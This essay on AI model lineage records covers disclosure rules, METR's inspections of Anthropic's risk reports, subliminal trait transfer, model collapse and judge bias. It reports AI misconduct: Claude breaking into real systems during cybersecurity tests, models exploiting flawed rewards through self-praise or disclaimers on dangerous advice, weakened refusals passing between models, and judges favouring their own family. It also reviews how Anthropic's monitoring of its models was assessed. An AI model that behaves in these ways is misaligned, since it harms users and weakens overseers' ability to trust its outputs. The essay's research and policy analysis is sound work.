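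A better rule would require the developer to report what it had checked, whether or not it found a fault. Model C's sample record lists Model B's faults in safety testing as "none known", which a developer could truthfully write without having looked for any. Having to write "not tested on medical questions" would have given the developer less to gain by not testing, and the entry would have warned readers about the gap before the outside researcher found the fault.

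## The case for inspection over disclosure

All the proposals so far rely heavily on developers to describe their own work accurately. A fourth view is that written disclosure achieves little unless someone with access to the company checks it and can act on the results. The EU's experience gives this view some support, since the threat of fines got companies to publish summaries, but most of the summaries were uninformative.

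### Three gaps

Shen and colleagues think lawmakers make three mistakes about data transparency, and they describe each as a gap:

- The specification gap is between what a rule is for and what it tells companies to disclose.
- The enforcement gap is between what a rule requires and what anyone makes companies do.
- The impact gap is between compliance and any real change in how developers build models.

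Those gaps concern training data, but they also affect a lineage statement. Suppose the developer of the invented Model C publishes this true sentence: "We used Models A and B to generate synthetic data, score answers and support evaluation."

A legislator might have required the statement so that people could learn whether a fault in one model affects another. But when the outside researcher reports that version 1.4 of Model B overlooks dangerous medical advice, readers can't tell which version the developer used, or that Model B graded all of the safety tests. Shen and colleagues find similar mismatches in existing law. The laws they examined require only general descriptions of training data, but someone who wants to know whether a company trained on their personal data needs to be able to search the data. A full lineage record would close much of this gap for Model C but would do less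 about the other two.

The developer might claim, for example, that staff regraded 100 of Model B's safety results when they had regraded only ten. Outsiders couldn't discover this by questioning Model C, because the model would be the same either way. Shen and colleagues similarly point out that nobody can confirm by querying a model that people consented to the use of their data in training it.

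Advocates of AI disclosure often cite the nutrition label as an example to follow, but Shen and colleagues treat it as a warning. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed standard labels in 1973. In 1994 it tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, later stopped random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels. Federal law allows competitors to sue over such labels, but not consumers. The juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over its pomegranate claims while regulators were investigating POM's own claims about disease.

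Disclosure rules will probably be harder to enforce for AI than for food. A laboratory can measure the vitamin C in a carton of juice, but no test of a finished model can show how many results staff regraded. Weak enforcement isn't inevitable, though. Shen and colleagues see signs that Mexico enforces its food labels more strictly.

Even a complete and truthful statement might change nothing. Customers would have to understand it and have a better model to switch to, and the developer would have to respond when they left. If every good model had learned from a judge like Model B, customers would have no better alternative. Companies can also protect themselves by disclosing too much. After the US required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it, because a company is less likely to face a penalty for declaring an allergen unnecessarily than for leaving one out. A developer could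 list every model it owns as a possible contributor, which would make the record useless for tracing a fault.

Shen and colleagues want to keep disclosure, but with a clear purpose for each rule and one agency with enough money to enforce it. They advise against requiring disclosure of facts that nobody can verify unless the law also sets up a way to verify them. An inspector could close much of the enforcement gap, but could close the impact gap only with some power to make the developer change course.

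### Decisions that the record leaves out

Orr argued in October 2026 that a list of a dataset's contents gives little idea of why the developer chose them. More detailed forms wouldn't solve this problem. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own crawlers, programs that collect web pages for training, and outsiders don't know what determines which pages the crawlers collect first. Research on crawlers shows that the order of collection can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions.

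Orr also points out that developers build datasets by trial and error, then document them as a tidy sequence of steps. The documentation leaves out the moments when someone could have made a different decision.

Model C's sample record has the same weakness. According to the record, Model A rewrote 12% of the pretraining text and sometimes dropped units from tables. If an engineer had warned that this could be dangerous in tables of drug doses, and a manager had decided that fixing it would take too long, readers of the record would not know. A rule could require developers to explain their main decisions, but they would write those explanations afterwards. An inspector could read the messages sent at the time and question the engineer.

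### Auditors inside the companies

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* proposes standard reports on automated research and also asks for inspection. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy published the paper in September 2026. Its 22 authors include senior scientists from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, which the proposals would affect.

One proposal is to supervise frontier AI companies through embedded auditors, who would work inside the companies. The companies would also report how they divide their research spending, and whether and how they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. Reports on those decisions show why both measures might be useful. Suppose an agent drafted the plan to use Model B as Model C's judge, and a manager approved it in two minutes. The company could truthfully report that a person had made the decision, but an auditor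 who saw the plan and the approval might describe the decision differently.

Speed is another reason to have someone on site. According to the paper, automated research could compress years of progress into months. If research ran at ten times its present speed, a quarterly report would cover two and a half years of progress at today's pace, and officials would read about most of it too late to intervene. The paper also proposes monitoring high-stakes experiments and creating a way to shut them down.

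Anthropic has already promised a voluntary form of inspection. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes and criticizes the pledge. The evaluators would examine training processes as well as finished models, which matters for lineage because an AI judge does its work during training.

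The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The act would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in June 2027, the evaluators might not arrive until December 2028.

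### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic is the best available example of what an outsider with access can add. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer didn't intend) was low as of July. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors its own use of its models by reviewing activity afterwards and blocking some actions. Anthropic left some material out of the public version.

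Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed the internal version in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working from that document alone. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of its safeguards and alignment training. This reassurance is temporary, since the models keep getting more capable. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

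The internal version of the report included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could have known that something was missing, but not that it would make the monitoring look worse. This is strong evidence that access matters, though anyone without the internal report has to trust METR's assessment.

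The review also shows the limits of reading a company's own account. METR could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion, but it couldn't establish from the report alone that the evidence was accurate or complete.

Inspection had already found an error in an earlier report. In May, METR (2026) used some non-public material to review Anthropic's February report, which argued that the risk from automated research was very low. METR found that Anthropic, in a survey of its staff about their use of the model, had counted a missing answer to one question as a negative answer. METR judged the report's evidence inadequate but accepted its conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

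METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release in September. It had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November.

| Subject and month of publication | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1's research abilities, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days of access to the model | Could review and edit it; METR approved the final version |
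| Misalignment, October | The internal risk report | Could redact or veto it, but made no redactions |
| AI's effect on the speed of research, November | The private risk report and extensive other non-public data | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research by then. A public form would probably not reveal that kind of disagreement, because the company would fill it in using its own interpretation.

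Anthropic said its redactions protected information that could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence. The balance between confidentiality and public scrutiny had been better in October 2025, when METR judged in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the redactions in Anthropic's report were justified overall. By November 2026 METR could see more, but the public could check less of its reasoning. The extra access also left some questions open, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

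Preparing for an outside review can also uncover incidents that a company's own search missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

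### Who would inspect, and with what powers?

SE Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check on it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It takes no cash from the companies for its work but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. SE Gyges also points out that Anthropic could end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor.

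METR's critical reviews are some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. But Anthropic could publish those reviews and carry on as before. A finding that should delay a profitable launch would test METR's independence much more. The better reply is that these objections concern voluntary inspection by METR, and a law could give inspectors secure access and require them to be independent. Government inspectors could also be captured by the industry, because many of the people qualified for the job would come from AI companies and might want to go back.

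Staffing is a serious problem for either kind of inspector. METR had about 35 employees when SE Gyges wrote in September. In August METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, which should let it hire more people if it can find them. Shen and colleagues think government agencies have few, if any, AI experts. They add that even the food agencies, which employ many scientists, can't afford to verify a significant share of labels.

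Supporters can answer that only a few companies build the most advanced models, while food regulators face hundreds of thousands of label claims. But each company has a great deal of material to inspect. Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. If 35 people each read one a minute for eight hours a day, they would need about 550 working days, so Anthropic had Claude read them instead. Outside inspectors would also have to use AI or examine samples, and if they used the company's own model, they would need some reason to trust its answers.

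It is also unclear what inspectors could do about a problem they found. Suppose an embedded auditor had noticed in August, before Model C's release, that Model B was giving passing grades to dangerous medical advice. Under terms like METR's, the auditor could tell the company and perhaps publish a redacted warning. Under the SAFE AI draft, the government could block a dangerous model, but one faulty test grader might not justify that. A more modest order would be useful here, such as having people regrade the medical answers before release. An inspection law would need to provide for such orders as well as for emergencies.

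### Why inspectors need lineage records

Inspectors would need developers to keep records at least as detailed as the sample record for Model C, even if the public never saw them. An inspector who arrived three months after the release and found no record would have to reconstruct Model B's role from old logs and the memories of engineers, some of whom might have left. If the engineers had consulted a chatbot about the training plan and saved nothing, there would be no evidence to inspect.

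With a record, the inspector could ask for the 2,000 answers that staff rescored, recount how often they agreed with Model B, and confirm from the logs that version 1.4 gave the scores. Checking a sample would often be enough. If 5% of the entries in a large set of records were false, a random sample of 60 would include at least one false entry about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^60).

Omissions are harder to find. Shen and colleagues distinguish between checking that a developer used the data it disclosed and checking that it disclosed all the data it used. The second check is very difficult for someone who doesn't know what to look for. Anthropic had this problem with its own files, because it held the transcripts of the fourth incident but hadn't included them in its search.

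Technical tests can sometimes detect an undisclosed ancestor. Inspectors could also compare the lineage record with documents the company keeps for other reasons, such as computing logs and bills. If Model C's developer paid another AI company for millions of generated answers, and the lineage record lists only Models A and B, the inspector should ask how the developer used those answers.

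## Whether traits and errors pass from model to model

All four views depend partly on how much one model inherits from another. If Model B's blind spot for dangerous medical advice can't spread to Model C, it matters only for the tests that Model B graded, and much of the lineage record would interest few people other than licence holders. Experiments show that some traits and errors spread. The evidence is strongest for errors in the scores that an AI judge gives during training, and weaker for the idea that a model can pass on a trait through text unrelated to that trait.

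### A love of owls, passed on in numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and then had it continue lists of random numbers. A filter discarded badly formatted answers, 23–38% of the total according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Cloud's team then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same model without the owl instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. Although the sequences never mentioned an animal, the student became more likely to name the owl as its favourite. Traits could also pass through computer code and written-out reasoning.

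Other teams have reproduced the effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, initially mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions about animals. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4%.

Transfer mostly failed when the teacher and the student had different base models, meaning the models they were before this training. A theorem from Cloud and colleagues helps to explain why. Suppose the teacher and the student start from the same weights, and that training then moves the teacher's weights by a small amount δ. The student takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any data at all, which changes its own weights by Δ. The theorem says that this step can't take the student away from the teacher, as measured by the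 loss (the error score) that the teacher was trained to reduce. In symbols, to a first approximation,

δ · Δ ≥ 0.

This is easiest to see when the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let J be the grid of numbers that gives the effect of each weight on each output. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ, and a training step of size η changes the student's weights by

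Δ = η JᵀJδ.

Multiplying by δ gives δ · Δ = η|Jδ|², which is a square and can't be negative.

In a model with two weights and one output, let J = (3, 1) be the output's gradient with respect to the weights, and δ = (0.1, 0.2) the change in the teacher's weights. The teacher's output is higher by 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so a training step with learning rate η changes the student's weights by η × (1.5, 0.5). Both weights increase, as the teacher's did, although the student was trained only to match one output. If those weights also affect the student's answers about owls, those answers shift too.

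A student that starts from different weights has a different J, so matching the teacher's numbers may push it in any direction. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found a similar mechanism in language models. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and the student learns nearly the same shift from the teacher's numbers. Different models represent owls in different directions, so the shift has little to do with owls in a student from another model family.

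The theorem covers only one training step, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out, and real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested a longer run using a small teacher network that recognises handwritten digits. They gave the teacher three extra outputs with no meaning and trained a student to match only those outputs on images of random noise. The student reached 55% accuracy at recognising digits, though it had never seen any in training. About 78% of its training steps moved very slightly in the direction of the teacher's skill. When the researchers removed that part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing.

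### How fragile is the effect?

Nief and colleagues think that subliminal learning in language models is a by-product of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of extra ones. The effect was strongest when that set was medium-sized and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. With a blank system prompt, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9%.

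Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with LoRA-style training. Large developers usually update all of a model's weights in the main stages of training, which is a good reason to doubt that the effect is common there. That reason isn't conclusive, because Cloud's team got some of its most reliable results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models. Small changes to the data can also prevent the effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text did so.

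Harmful traits can also pass from model to model. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened two models' tendency to refuse harmful requests, then had them answer harmless prompts. Student models trained on those answers inherited up to 32% of this weakening with Llama 2 and up to 61% with Qwen2.5. With Llama 2, mild weakening of the teacher hardly passed on. Each student had the same base model as its teacher, and the researchers used a form of LoRA.

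But traits can sometimes pass between models that don't share a base. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) studied a teacher model that selects training data instead of writing it. The data consisted of pairs of answers, with one marked as better. The researchers calculated how much a biasing instruction raised the teacher's preference for the better answer in each pair, and kept the pairs with the largest increases. Training on those pairs passed the bias to students from other model families.

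This result shows that one model can influence another without writing any of its training data. The researchers chose the pairs to produce this effect, so it isn't evidence that ordinary filtering spreads bias. The EU's public summary exempts models that only clean data, and the result is some reason to think that exemption is too broad.

### Ten generations of owls

Cloud's team tested a single step from teacher to student. Vo and colleagues repeated it ten times in each of three lineages, all based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They first fine-tuned a teacher on 90 examples that named the owl. The teacher then wrote 30,000 number sequences. They kept only the sequences made of digits and punctuation, and trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. Each student then wrote the number sequences for the next, and nothing else was passed between generations.

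The researchers measured the trait in two ways. They counted how many answers to 20 questions about choosing an animal mentioned an owl. They also recorded each model's internal activity as it read the questions, and measured how far that activity had shifted from the untrained model's activity in the direction that owl training had shifted the teachers' activity.

| | Answers mentioning an owl | Internal measure, as a share of the teacher's |
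|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 100% | 100% |
| Generation 1 | 55.6% | 71–80% |
| Generation 10 | 21.1% | 56–58% |
| Generation 10, blank system prompt | 0% | 26–29% |

The untrained model mentioned an owl in none of its 300 answers, so the 21.1% rate after ten generations is a real effect. Both measures fell most in the first generation. After that, each doubling of the number of generations reduced the internal measure by only about 7%. If that continued, the measure would be 45% of the teacher's after 100 generations, but ten generations are too few to show whether the trait would eventually disappear.

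The last row matters most for safety testing because the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls under a blank system prompt, so a tester would have concluded that the trait was gone. But the internal measure was positive on every question. When the researchers added one of these students' internal shifts to the untrained model, that model began to mention owls under the same blank prompt, in 18.9% of answers across the three lineages. A developer who knew that an ancestor favored owls would have reason to test the students under other prompts too.

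These lineages weren't typical. Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, and the share of sequences that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. They picked two of their three lineages because a lot of their data passed the filter. In another lineage, the teacher answered mostly in words, the filter removed nearly everything, and the trait died out.

A trait that grew with each generation would be more dangerous than one that faded. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven traits, including flattery of the user and misalignment, would grow this way. They used training text that openly displayed the trait. When each generation started again from the original model, the traits mostly held steady or faded. With document-style text, the trait grew stronger in only 12 of 270 trials. When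 a trait did grow, the writing usually got worse, and one model trained to be superstitiously optimistic ended up writing mostly lucky emojis.

Traits grew reliably in only one set-up, where each model kept its predecessor's weights and was trained to prefer the predecessor's answers over the original model's. A developer that keeps updating one model this way therefore has more to check than one that starts afresh and reuses only the text earlier models wrote.

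Developers may also be able to find inherited traits that nobody has thought to test for. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) used one teacher model to generate datasets for several tasks, then fine-tuned the same base model on each. The skills varied between datasets, but the teacher's trait affected all the datasets in much the same way, so the researchers looked for the most consistent change in the weights. This recovered the teacher's favourite animal without any labels. The method always finds some consistent change, even if there is no hidden trait, so someone has to amplify the change and see how the model behaves to tell whether it reflects a trait. The method also requires access to the teacher and the base model's weights, which an outsider usually lacks.

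### Model collapse

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) explains that model collapse makes models worse over many generations, whereas subliminal learning can pass on a harmless trait in a single step. Collapse can happen even if no model in the lineage has a particular fault.

A simple example starts with a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a variance of 1. We draw 100 numbers from it and use their mean and variance to define a new bell curve. We then draw 100 numbers from the new curve and repeat.

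The calculated variance tends to be slightly too small, because the numbers lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. With n numbers, its expected value is (n − 1)/n times the old variance. For n = 100 that is a loss of 1% per generation, and after 100 generations the expected variance is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

Even this average overstates how much variance a typical run keeps, because a few runs with unusually high variance pull it up. In a typical run, only about 13% of the variance is left by then. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that with a fixed sample size the variance eventually falls to zero.

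Rare values disappear first. The original curve produces a number more than three standard deviations from the centre about once in 370 draws. A curve with the same centre but 37% of the variance would produce a number that far from the centre about once in 1.4 million draws. In a language model, the equivalent would be losing rare facts and unusual phrases.

This example discards the original data after the first generation, which a sensible developer wouldn't do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested both discarding and keeping the original data by training a series of small language models on simple children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, the models got steadily worse, and one eighth-generation story contained the phrase "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When the researchers kept the original stories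 and added the new ones, the error stayed level or fell.

They also ruled out the simplest alternative explanation, that the second approach worked only because it provided more data. Models trained on larger datasets made entirely of new machine-written stories still got worse, but more slowly. For a simpler class of models, they proved that keeping all the data keeps the error below a fixed limit. Their image models did less well, and the generated faces gradually lost details such as glasses even when they kept the original photographs.

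GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories in the language experiment. The benefit therefore came from keeping those stories, and the experiment doesn't show that the original data needs to be written by people.

The newest results, in Turgeman and Tirer's *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026), are more reassuring. They cover the case where the original numbers stay in the pool used to fit the bell curve. If the pool starts with 100 real numbers, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the true value, however much generated data is added. If every new batch also includes a fixed share of real data, even a tiny one, the estimates eventually converge on the true values, whether or not the developer knows which numbers are real.

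Once more than half of each new batch is model-generated, however, the estimate of the mean improves more slowly than it could, and the delay grows without limit as the share of real data approaches zero. That share is therefore worth knowing, although the EU's form has no field for it. But model collapse is little reason for alarm about any developer that keeps its old data and continues to collect new text.

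Keeping the original data also helps less with errors that always go in the same direction. If Model A drops the units from every table it rewrites, adding more of its output won't cancel out the mistakes.

### How a judge's error becomes a habit

Errors that always go the same way are especially harmful in a judge, because training rewards the answers the judge scores highly. Suppose Model C writes four answers to a medical question and Model B scores them from 0 to 1. As before, Model B misses dangerous advice when it comes with a disclaimer to see a doctor. Many training methods compare each score with the average for the same question and make answers that score above the average more likely.

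| Answer | Correct score | Model B's score | Correct training signal | Signal from Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (two answers) | 0.8 each | 0.8 each | +0.35 each | +0.15 each |
| Dangerous | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.35 | −0.55 |
| Dangerous, with a disclaimer | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.35 | +0.25 |

One wrong score has made the worst kind of answer the one that training encourages most. Because Model B makes the same mistake each time, Model C gradually learns to add disclaimers to dangerous advice. If Model B's scores were instead randomly too high or too low, the errors would mostly cancel out over thousands of questions.

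In a controlled experiment reported in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on scores from a larger Qwen model. They added a known error to the scores. In one set of runs, an answer got an extra 0.5 if it contained self-praise. The researchers also recorded the score without the bonus to see whether the answers were really improving.

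At first the model improved normally. Then it discovered the bonus, and the score used in training kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. The model ended up worse than before it had any of this training:

| Test | Before training | After training with normal scores | After training with a self-praise bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench (following instructions) | 31.7 | 33.3 | 23.7 |
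| HealthBench (medical questions) | 42.8 | 47.4 | 36.1 |

The team tried four errors on two sets of tasks, and the model learned to exploit the error in six of the eight combinations. In the other two, the model probably produced the rewarded feature too rarely to learn that it was rewarded. It found errors sooner when good answers often contained the rewarded feature anyway. This is a concern for Model C, since good medical answers often tell the reader to see a doctor.

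On Arena-Hard, a general test that another model grades, the self-praising model trained on instructions scored 10.5, better than the normally trained model's 8.5. A developer that relied on that test would have missed the damage.

### Goblins at OpenAI

OpenAI described a similar case in *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which explains why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this signal tended to score answers higher if they mentioned a goblin or gremlin.

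The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, goblins also became more common in answers without that personality. OpenAI thinks the habit then reinforced itself because the company reused some of the models' answers as training examples. GPT-5.5 began training before anyone had found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 used these words more than GPT-5.4 had, although OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality.

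OpenAI didn't train a second GPT-5.5 without the goblin examples, so this case is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. But it is the best public evidence that a faulty reward can affect several generations of frontier models. The fault was also very easy to spot, since OpenAI could search for "goblin" and remove the examples. A slight tendency to accept unfinished work can't be found with a word search.

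AI judges often accept work they should reject. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of AI agents that operate computers, and found that every judge's most common error was accepting an incomplete task as a success, which made up at least 48% of its mistakes. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) deliberately introduced errors into the rewards for arithmetic problems, and found that rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes.

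A teacher model that scores its student's writing token by token, as in NVIDIA's training of Nemotron 3 Ultra, can cause the same problem. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a case in which the teacher gave high scores to rare, faulty answers, and training made those answers common. The student recovered when the researchers excluded them.

In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to exploit a flawed reward also showed more misalignment on general tests, while models that never found the flaw did not. Telling the models in the training prompt that the exploit was acceptable largely prevented this.

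Judges inherit biases as well. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same human preferences. When scoring one-word answers for the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest. In the researchers' own training runs, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to overcome the difference between Gemma and Llama on this kind of question. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after that many comparisons. A record that names a judge but not its base model therefore omits part of the reason for the judge's scores.

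### What this makes worth reporting

Four facts about a contributing model would help someone judge what a new model might have inherited:

- **Its base model, and whether the new model shares it.** Subliminal transfer is much more likely if they do. For a judge, the base model also hints at its biases.
- **Its exact version.** OpenAI's goblins became more or less common from one release to the next, so "a GPT-5 model" wouldn't tell a reader enough.
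- **How the developer filtered its output.** A filter that removes a word will stop a visible habit. It may do nothing about a subliminal one, which paraphrasing might destroy.
- **How much original data the developer kept alongside the synthetic data.** This is the main protection against collapse.

The sample record for Model C has a column for the version but none for the base model or filtering. According to the record, Model A rewrote 12% of the pretraining text, but readers can't assume that people wrote the other 88%. For models used as judges, the column for known faults is the most useful, because consistent scoring errors are the best-established way for faults to spread.

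The evidence for reporting a shared base model is the least certain. Most of the experiments on subliminal learning used models with about 7 billion weights, a form of LoRA, and training data from a single teacher. A frontier developer mixes data from many sources and usually trains all the weights, and either difference might make the effect disappear.

A developer could test whether traits pass from model to model by planting a harmless one. It would make two versions of a teacher, one of which slightly prefers a particular spreadsheet layout. Both would write training examples on unrelated subjects, and the developer would filter these as usual. It would then train students by its normal method, with the teacher's examples making up 1%, 10% or 50% of the data. Half the students would share the teacher's base model. Each condition would need several teachers, given how much Vo and colleagues'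 eight teachers differed, and the developer would need to test the students under several system prompts. The best students would then teach another generation.

In a parallel experiment, the developer would leave the data unchanged and have the judge slightly favour the same spreadsheet layout. This would show how small a scoring error can be and still produce a habit in a frontier model.

If the students of both teachers behaved alike even at 50%, developers could reasonably leave the shared base out of the record for models that only wrote text. If the planted preference appeared at 1%, even a minor contributor would be worth listing. The developer could run all of these tests at the fine-tuning stage, without paying for new pretraining. Testing inheritance through pretraining text would be much more expensive at full scale, so it would probably have to be done on smaller models.

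## Whether related models can be trusted to test each other

Good safety tests might catch a fault passed on from an earlier model before the new model is released. But other models now write, run and grade many of those tests, and the tester is often closely related to the model being tested. In the invented case, Model B scored Model C's answers during training and later graded its safety tests. Model B might grade work that resembles its own too leniently, or miss faults that it shares. There is good evidence that both happen, though most of it comes from exam questions and general chat, and very little from safety tests.

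### Favouring the family

Self-preference is the tendency of an AI judge to rate its own outputs higher than they deserve. It is hard to measure, since a good model may prefer its own answers because they are better.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem for model families in *Who Judges Matters*. They had a judge from each of four open model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare answers from every pair of families. No judge scored its own answers, only those of other models, from its own family or from different ones. Each judge saw every pair in both orders for 194 prompts, which gave 9,312 judgments in total.

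Awuni and colleagues measured bias by comparing how different judges treated the same family's answers. When bias was measured by how much more often a judge picked its own family than the others, the Qwen judge looked heavily biased and the Yi judge looked neutral, mostly because Qwen's answers were strong and Yi's were weak. The table gives the share of comparisons each family won, counting a tie as half a win.

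| Family that wrote the answers | Judged by its own family | Judged by the other three, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Every model family did better with a judge from the same family, by 6.7 percentage points on average. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for length, style and the opinions of human graders. Familiarity may explain much of it. Judges gave each token in their own family's text about twice the probability they gave tokens in other families' text, and controlling for this cut the estimated bias by 61%.

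Answer order was a bigger problem than model family. When the researchers swapped the two answers, the judges picked a different winner 55.4% of the time.

These models date from 2024. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text, including newer models. All the judges favoured their own outputs, Gemini 2.5 Pro fairly strongly and GPT-4o only weakly.

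Anthropic checks whether its models grade a transcript more leniently when told that Claude wrote it. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the difference was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for that model and for Claude Opus 4.6, but larger for the older and smaller Haiku 4.5. In September 2026, however, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was slightly more lenient towards transcripts labelled as Claude's, the first model to show this since Opus 4.7.

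Anthropic's check measures the effect of a label. A judge can also favour a relative's work without knowing whose it is.

### Preference leakage

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed this with small models trained on a judge's writing. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the fine-tuned copies against each other.

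Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of its comparisons with Gemini's student when GPT-4o is the judge, and 40% when Gemini is. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The researchers calculate the same excess for Gemini and its student, and their score is the average of the two.

For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with one small model as the student and 27.9% with another. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero with both students, so leakage doesn't affect every pair of models. The researchers then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using GPT-4o, Gemini and the first student.

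| Relation of the judge to the model that wrote the data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's outputs | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

The second row shows that leakage can survive an extra generation, so a list of the new model's direct parents wouldn't be enough to reveal it.

The judges favoured their own students' answers even though they did no better than chance at recognising them. A small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time, so the teachers had left some mark on the text. That mark was partly stylistic. When the researchers had another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, though the score for Llama and Gemini fell only from 18.8% to 14.6%.

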